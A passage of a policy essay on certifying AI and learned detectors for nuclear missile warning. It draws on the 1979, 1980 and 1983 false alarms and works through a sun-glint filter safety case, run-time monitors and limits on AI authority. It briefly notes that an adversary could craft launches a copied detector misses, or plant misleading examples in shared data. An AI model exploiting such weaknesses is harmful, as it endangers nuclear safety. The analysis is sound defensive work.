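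The Air Force manual would have prohibited NORAD's tests of unfinished software on live warning computers, because it allows only certified configurations into service. It also requires an independent review of test software that imitates part of a weapon system. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider communication errors, including "masquerade", in which a message from the wrong source is accepted as genuine. A simulated attack on a live display fits that description. DO-178C would have been less help, since each program might have processed the simulated missiles exactly as its requirements specified.

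The clause in the Air Force manual most relevant to the false counts of June 1980 requires that an error in any two bits of a critical signal not produce another valid signal. In the usual binary code, 2, 6 and 9 each differ from 0 by no more than two bits, so the clause would have ruled out every false digit in the accounts of May and June 1980. The seven-bit codes in the earlier example of a cyclic check meet this requirement, but the manual also prohibits patterns made up entirely of zeros, which would rule out the code for zero.

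The later audit found that NORAD's contractors had traced requirements to tests well, but such tracing would not have exposed the missing check on outgoing messages. DO-178C has a partial remedy. When programmers make a design choice that no higher requirement calls for, they must record it as a "derived requirement" and send it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. The decision to test the lines with messages formatted as attack warnings was probably such a choice. A safety engineer reviewing it might have asked what would happen if the zeros changed.

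Outcome-based rules could also have helped in June 1980, because the circuit had already produced brief false counts on 28 May. The instruction Hayes describes requires a regional warning unit that releases false data to prevent further releases, if necessary by disconnecting itself until someone corrects the problem. A similar rule might have led NORAD to switch to its backup computer after the May counts. It would also have discouraged NORAD from restoring the faulty configuration after 3 June while that configuration could still send messages to bomber bases.

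The flaw behind the 1983 alarm is the hardest to find under any of these standards. The Air Force manual requires tests with data that represent operational use, but it relies on a document that lists the expected environments. If that list had left out the lighting conditions of that night, Oko could have passed every test. ISO 21448 would have helped more, because it requires designers to look for conditions that could mislead a working sensor. But Oko's designers had already considered sunlight and chosen a viewing angle to keep it out. An assessor with no recordings of the rare conditions in which sunlight still reached the sensor might well have accepted that as sufficient.

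## What standard AI in a warning system should meet

No existing standard would clearly have caught all three of the best-known false alarms, but the repairs that followed them suggest what a better standard would require. All nine requirements in the table apply to any software, but six need a new form when a component has learned its behaviour from data.

| Requirement | Incident behind it | For a learned component |
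|---|---|---|
| Separate test data from live data | Simulated attack of November 1979 | New form: also label exercises in the training data and keep test events out of it |
| Authenticate the source of data | Simulated attack of November 1979 | New form: training data need proof of origin too |
| Make idle messages unlike attack messages | False counts of June 1980 | Unchanged |
| Check messages end to end | False counts of June 1980 | Unchanged |
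| Let the sender see what others receive | False counts of June 1980 | Unchanged |
| Keep raw sensor data available | November 1979 and June 1980 | New form: the data must reach officers without passing through the model |
| Test rare natural conditions | Moonrise of 1960, probable sunlight of 1983 | New form: search for misleading conditions across the whole operating domain |
| Record minor errors | Brief false counts of 28 May 1980 | New form: record near misses as well as failures |
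| Recertify after change | Software trap that failed on 6 June 1980 | New form: repeat every test after each retraining |

The three unchanged requirements concern how messages travel. Engineers can meet them with short programs and prove that the programs are correct, so there is no reason to wait for agreement about AI.

Raw data are most useful when displayed beside the processed result. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, the boards in June 1980 showed the sensors' indications alongside the computer's output, so officers could see at once that the sensors had detected nothing. Replacing both with a single confidence score would remove that comparison, even if the raw data still existed elsewhere in the building.

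A false alarm in 1978 is an example of what a record of minor errors might have contained. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 4.42 that afternoon. The conference ended seven minutes later, when NORAD found a computer error in the North Dakota radar system. An attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was one of the last sensors that would detect an incoming missile. Two years later, NORAD still kept no records of false data from its own computers.

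A learned detector can come close to a false alarm without anyone noticing. If its threshold is 0.5, a glint that scores 0.49 triggers no alert. Operators should therefore log events that score near the threshold and cases where the detector disagrees with another sensor.

Slow recertification after every change could do harm. Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade to warning computers took five to seven years, under the same purchasing rules as payroll computers. If a retrained model had to wait that long, known faults would stay in service. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes continuous, incremental assurance as an alternative to the slow, costly traditional kind. For a learned component, this could mean that each new version must pass a fixed set of automatic tests within days, on events that the developers never see.

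### The argument for limited authority

These requirements do not settle how much a learned component should be allowed to decide. One argument for a limit runs as follows:

1. A component's authority should not exceed what the evidence about it supports.
2. The evidence for learned components falls far short of the rate a warning system needs, taken here as one false alarm per 1,000 years.
3. Learned components may therefore inform a warning but not determine it.

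A component determines a warning if changing its output alone would change whether the system reports an attack. It merely informs a warning if people or other components can still reach either result.

The best objection to the first premise is that it would also disqualify the present system. Nobody has shown that the radars, the satellites or the officers on duty meet the target, and NORAD held six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years. Also, a component that is left out might have detected an attack that the older equipment missed.

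But the premise limits how much authority a component has, not whether it can be part of the system, and most of the old system respected that limit. NORAD's commander compared several sources before judging whether there was a threat. The clearest exception was the Strategic Air Command's instruction to alert its crews on any indication of attack, which meant that a faulty 46-cent chip could cause them to start their bombers' engines. The Air Force changed that instruction after June 1980, so the false alarms helped establish the practice that the premise describes.

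A defender of AI can reply to the second premise that the target applies to the whole system. A detector that raises a false alarm once in ten years could still be part of a system that meets the target, if a second channel with independent errors has to confirm each alarm. The evidence is also much better for single launches than for a mass attack.

This reply is correct, but it supports the conclusion, because the combined system meets the target only because the detector cannot raise an alarm alone. Conventional programs have the same shortfall in test evidence. Engineers can often make up for it with proofs when the program is short, but no such proofs are available for recognising a missile plume.

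The weakest point is the step to the conclusion, because people may do whatever the component advises. In Tao's experiment, participants whose AI adviser had seemed reliable launched a strike in the last crisis far more often than those without an AI. If that difference came from the advice, it changed the decisions of more than a fifth of the group, although every participant was free to ignore it. A rule that AI may only inform people therefore needs a measurement of how often its output alone changes what they do.

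### Four positions on admission

Among published work, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) comes closest to arguing that learned components should be kept out of the warning path altogether. It calls for binding prohibitions on AI in "nuclear deployment pipelines" and for either banning or tightly constraining AI advice on nuclear strategy. Its reasons include the stakes, the speed of events, and the opacity and drift of AI under real conditions. The paper is mainly about launch decisions, but these reasons apply to warning too.

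Exclusion is also more practical, because an inspector can check whether a model is connected to the warning system much more easily than how far an officer trusts it. Simpler remedies were available for every false alarm examined so far.

The drawback of banning learned detectors is that written rules also make mistakes. In NASA's search for exploding meteors, the learned detector raised far fewer false alarms than the written filters and also missed fewer meteors. A ban would rule out any similar gain in missile warning. It would also have to define exactly which software it covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says that early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of AI", but doesn't specify whether these learned from data.

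Others would allow machine-learning components in an advisory role, alongside an independent conventional path. Agahi wants AI to support human judgement, not replace it, and thinks it could help rule out false tracks and spot faulty sensors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a suitable design, in which separate "guards" check the output of a machine-learning sensor for signs that the sensor has failed or is operating outside its intended environment. This limits which parts of the system need a high level of trust. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a similar design for cars because machine-learned perception is difficult to assure.

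The strongest reason for this arrangement is that if the adviser fails, the conventional path still delivers the warning the country would have had without AI. Evaluators then mainly have to show that the two paths are separate, which is much easier than showing that a neural network is right.

Keeping the two paths separate may be harder than building them separately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network meant to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. AI is central to the part of the plan called "make sense", and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A shared network could bring the same model's output into both paths. Budget officials might also ask why they should keep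 paying for an older path that seldom gives a different result from the new one.

A third group would compare AI with the present system instead of an ideal one. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) come closest to this view in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They ask whether American nuclear command and control would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answer, "We do not know." Their original article, Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, argues that new weapons may soon leave too little time to detect an attack, decide and direct a response. They favour an automated response, which goes much further than a performance test for warning software. A reply in War on the Rocks accepts that automation could help warning analysts by taking over "grunt work", but questions whether nuclear command needs the same delegation.

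The performance test is very practical because evaluators could finish it. NORAD had six serious alarms in seven years, or 0.86 a year. If a new system ran for three and a half years without one, evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. Showing that it met the target of one per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years, and a standard that no system can be shown to meet tends to favour whatever is already installed.

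But a system with fewer false alarms can be more dangerous if those alarms are more convincing. Suppose officers accept as real 1 in 100 erratic alarms, like those of June 1980, and half of all convincing ones. On average, they would accept 0.06 false alarms from a system that produced six erratic ones, and 0.5 from a system that produced one convincing one. The second system would produce one-sixth as many false alarms, but officers would accept about eight times as many of them. The comparison must also include missed attacks, for which neither system has a record.

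The remaining position is to judge the whole organisation, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond. Hart and Goldwater took this approach in concluding that the total system had worked in June 1980. Podvig gives it a stronger basis, because he considers the Soviet decision not to rely on launching on warning perhaps the most important protection against false alarms. The same detector would be far more dangerous in a country willing to launch before the first explosions.

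That protection can change without any change to the software. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision also mentions massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant to create uncertainty for an attacker and do not prove that Russia prefers launch on warning. A certificate should still state which response policy it assumes.

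Podvig also lists the poor reputation of Soviet warning equipment among the things that reduced the danger, because operators readily suspected a malfunction. A better detector would make them less ready to suspect one, and evaluators who tested only the software would miss that effect. The main drawback of judging the whole organisation is that capable people can compensate for a bad component and so hide it. In 1980 the total system was judged to have worked, even though it used a message design that nobody should have approved.

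On the evidence so far, the adviser position is the best of the four for recognising missiles, where written rules perform poorly and proof is unavailable. It is sensible to require an adviser to pass a performance test before it is used, and the response policy should affect how much influence the adviser gets. The exclusionists are right about message checks and data routing, because those jobs do not need learning.

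### A proposed risk-assessment framework

The Federation of American Scientists memo offers a way to examine people and software together. Five bodies would write a standard framework for assessing AI in nuclear systems: Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear forces, as full members or on a subcommittee.

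The framework could test how often a model invents information, using realistic and, if necessary, secret data. It could also test the system with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on both the software and its users. The tests with tired operators would be especially valuable because they could measure how often operators follow the system's advice.

The proposal is incomplete as a standard because it sets no minimum level of performance. Two of its three main concerns, invented content and excessive trust in human-like output, also come largely from generative AI, while an infrared detector may not generate text at all. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, deliberately leaves many details open so that developers can combine existing standards. That is reasonable for a framework, but a certificate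 has to specify what a particular component may do.

### A learned sun-glint filter

A filter that recognises sunlight on clouds is among the more promising uses of machine learning in missile warning, and it addresses the probable cause of the 1983 alarm. The same network could either suppress any detection it classifies as a glint, so that nobody sees it, or only label the detection "probable glint" and pass it on.

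Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 glints a year look enough like launches that a crew must judge them. The crew rejects 99 per cent, which leaves two false alarms a year. The filter recognises 95 per cent of the glints, or 190. But 1 per cent of the time, the sun, the satellite and an enemy missile field line up so that the filter classifies every missile from that field as a glint.

A second satellite watches from another angle. It detects a similar reflection from only 1 in 100 of the glints and misses 1 in 1,000 real attacks. Its errors are independent of the first satellite's and of the filter's.

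| Arrangement | False alarms | Added chance of overlooking an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 per year | None |
| Filter suppresses glints | 1 per 10 years | 1 in 100 |
| Filter annotates; crew dismisses half of what it labels without checking | About 1 per year | 1 in 200 |
| Filter annotates; crew dismisses a labelled detection only if the second satellite sees nothing | 1 per 8 years | 1 in 100,000 |
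| No filter; crew dismisses anything the second satellite does not see | 1 per 50 years | 1 in 1,000 |

The suppressing filter reduces false alarms to a twentieth. The 190 glints it recognises never reach the crew, and the crew has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting each of the other ten as real. The drawback is a 1 in 100 chance that an attack arrives during the bad alignment and disappears from the satellite display. Radar would still detect the missiles, but some minutes later, and for missiles launched from submarines those minutes might be most of the time available.

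Annotation alone does not solve the problem, because its effect depends on how crews respond to the labels. If they ignored every label, the false alarm rate would stay at two a year. If they dismissed every labelled detection, annotation would have the same effect as suppression. Crews who dismiss half of the labelled detections get about half of the benefit of suppression and about half of its danger.

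The label is much more useful when it prompts a check against the second satellite. That satellite also sees about two of the 190 labelled glints, and the crew rejects nearly all of those. An attack goes unnoticed only if it comes during the bad alignment and the second satellite also fails. The probability of both is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000.

The last row shows that much of the reduction in false alarms comes from the second satellite. Using it without a filter would reduce them further, but its failure could then hide an attack at any time, not only when the filter had given a reason for doubt. The filter reduces the chance of overlooking an attack by a factor of 100 and adds about one false alarm every ten years.

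These figures assume that the attack comes at a random time. An enemy who knew about the alignment could time the attack to coincide with it. The suppressing filter would then almost certainly hide missiles launched from that field, while the annotating filter with a second satellite would still hide them only 1 time in 1,000.

Suppression would also damage the satellites' ability to disprove a false alarm. According to an article hosted by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research centre, the American warning satellites have so far been most valuable for showing leaders that nobody had launched any missiles. In November 1979 the satellite data showed no launches, which revealed that the attack was simulated. With a suppressing filter in place, officers would have had to ask whether there were no launches or the filter had removed them from the data.

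### The safety case for the filter

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in such an argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion has to be true if the supporting claims are true. This can require more evidence, but it exposes claims that nobody has supported. For the annotating filter, the main claim might be that the filter cannot by itself remove or delay a satellite detection, and that crews rarely dismiss a real launch because of a label. Four claims would support it:

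- Every detection reaches the crew whatever the filter's output. The routing program is short, so engineers can prove this.
- A detection goes out on time without a label if the filter is slow or has stopped. Engineers can prove this about the routing program too, given stated limits on the hardware.
- Crews dismiss a labelled detection only when a second satellite with a clear view sees nothing. Evaluators can test this by slipping wrongly labelled launches into exercises. If crews handled 60 of these correctly in a row, the evidence would support an error rate of at most 5 per cent.
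- The second satellite's data do not pass through the filter or share its software. Engineers can check this by inspecting the design and the equipment.

None of these claims is about the neural network's accuracy. Accuracy affects how useful the filter is, and evaluators can measure it well enough on recorded glints and launches. For the suppressing version, accuracy would be part of the safety case, which would have to show that no combination of sunlight, cloud and missile makes the filter discard an attack.

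Recordings could not show that, because countries mostly fire test missiles from test ranges, not from the silos they would use in a war. A filter could have an excellent record on real launches without ever having processed one from the direction an attack would come from. The annotating version could therefore be certified using evidence that engineers can collect, but the suppressing version should not be certified.

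The 5 per cent error rate for crews is still high for anything to do with nuclear war. It applies only when the filter has wrongly labelled a real launch, but an enemy might be able to cause such an error. Evaluators could run more exercises, or the display could block anyone from dismissing a labelled detection until the second satellite's data were on the screen. The display rule would be better because engineers could prove that it works.

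A certificate should state in advance what would make it void:

- Engineers retrain the filter, or change the sensor, its calibration or the satellite's orbit.
- The second satellite fails, or its data start to pass through the same software as the filter.
- A new procedure or program acts on the label automatically.
- Crews mishandle more wrongly labelled launches in exercises than the certificate allows.
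- The filter mislabels far more real launches than it did in testing.

The last condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the tests found that the filter mislabels 1 launch in 1,000, and satellites observe 3,000 launches a year. We would expect about three mistakes a year. If the tested error rate were still accurate, the probability of ten or more in a year would be about 1 in 900, so ten mistakes would be good reason to suspend the certificate.

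*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* describes monitors as a form of run-time certification, which moves part of the certification work from design to operation. Such a monitor could safely suspend the annotating filter by removing its labels, because every detection would still reach the crew. But switching off a suppressing filter in a crisis would suddenly send the crew all the glints it had been blocking.

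### Who should certify under secrecy

Strategic Command knows most about how a warning system would be used, but it also wants the system in service. Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, Strategic Command would help write the rules, apply them and rely on the result. The Air Force's manual for weapon software already separates developers from verifiers. Warning software needs a further separation between the command that uses it and the authority that approves it.

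Secrecy makes that separation more important. After the alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but must pursue their repairs "with a minimum of publicity". He did not want the alarms to weaken Soviet perceptions of the American deterrent. But nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have remained honest internally. Podvig adds that secrecy between parts of a nuclear organisation can keep them from learning from each other's accidents.

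Congress has shown that outsiders can review a secret system. Hart and Goldwater wrote classified and unclassified versions of their report. In 1985 GAO arranged to present its detailed assessment of the warning system in a closed session, and also testified publicly about the computer problems. The public testimony was detailed enough to show that false events had not stopped.

A certifying authority would need its own technical staff and full access to the models, test data and operating procedures. It would also have to report to Congress as well as the defence secretary. It could publish what each certified component may do, the kinds of evidence behind the approval, and how often it has suspended a certificate. It should keep a certified filter's weak spots secret, because an enemy could use a published list of the sun angles at which the filter performs poorly to choose when to attack.

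This would be expensive, and people who know both neural networks and missile warning well enough are probably scarce. There may still be time to build such an authority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

### What rival states could check

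Each country also depends on the quality of its rival's warning system. Five days after the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, the United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet government later called this reply unsatisfactory. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, and an American defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had similar safeguards.

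The two governments had some arrangements for discussing such dangers. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced the first publication of a 1976 agreement on NUCFLASH messages, named after the American code word for a nuclear incident that could lead to war. Either government can use such messages to explain an alarm, but they do not let the other inspect the system that produced it.

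Current commitments on AI are no easier to check. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, calls the American and Chinese agreement on this point only a starting point. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points to the lack of agreed definitions and accountability. It proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

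To test a rival's learned detector thoroughly, inspectors would need a copy of it, or at least the ability to run many inputs through it. They could use the same access to design a missile launch that the detector would miss. Inspecting older software could also reveal a rival's weak points, but a copy of a neural network would let inspectors search automatically for a way to disguise a launch.

Technical guarantees might avoid some of this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers mechanisms built into AI hardware that could reassure states about each other's AI development, including its effect on their nuclear deterrents. It acknowledges that the underlying instability could remain even if an agreement solved the other problems. Such mechanisms would probably be less useful for missile warning, because a small detector can run on a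 few ordinary chips in a closed bunker.

A simpler measure would help a state show later which model it had been using. The state could give its rival a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The rival could learn nothing useful about the weights from the code, but any change to them would produce a different code. After a false alarm, the state could show the certified model and its code to a trusted third party. This would prove that the model had existed when the state handed over the code, but not that the bunker had been running it.

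Rival states have the best prospects for cooperation in preventing false alarms, because neither wants the other to mistake sunlight or a research rocket for an attack. Each may still want to keep the option of evading the other's sensors, so they could exchange recordings of harmless events without sharing their detectors. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had collected an "enviable database of natural phenomena" from more than 15 years of satellite warning. Even a selection of such recordings, altered to disguise the sensors' exact capabilities, would let the other side test its system on more rare conditions.

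A rival could plant misleading examples in the recordings it shares, so each country should use them only to test its detector, never to train it. A false example in a test might waste engineers' time, but it could not teach the detector to ignore a real missile. Launch notices are easier to trust because the receiving country can watch the launch and see whether it matches the notice. The notice also has to reach the radar operators, which did not happen before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. Two countries could test this together with an announced launch.
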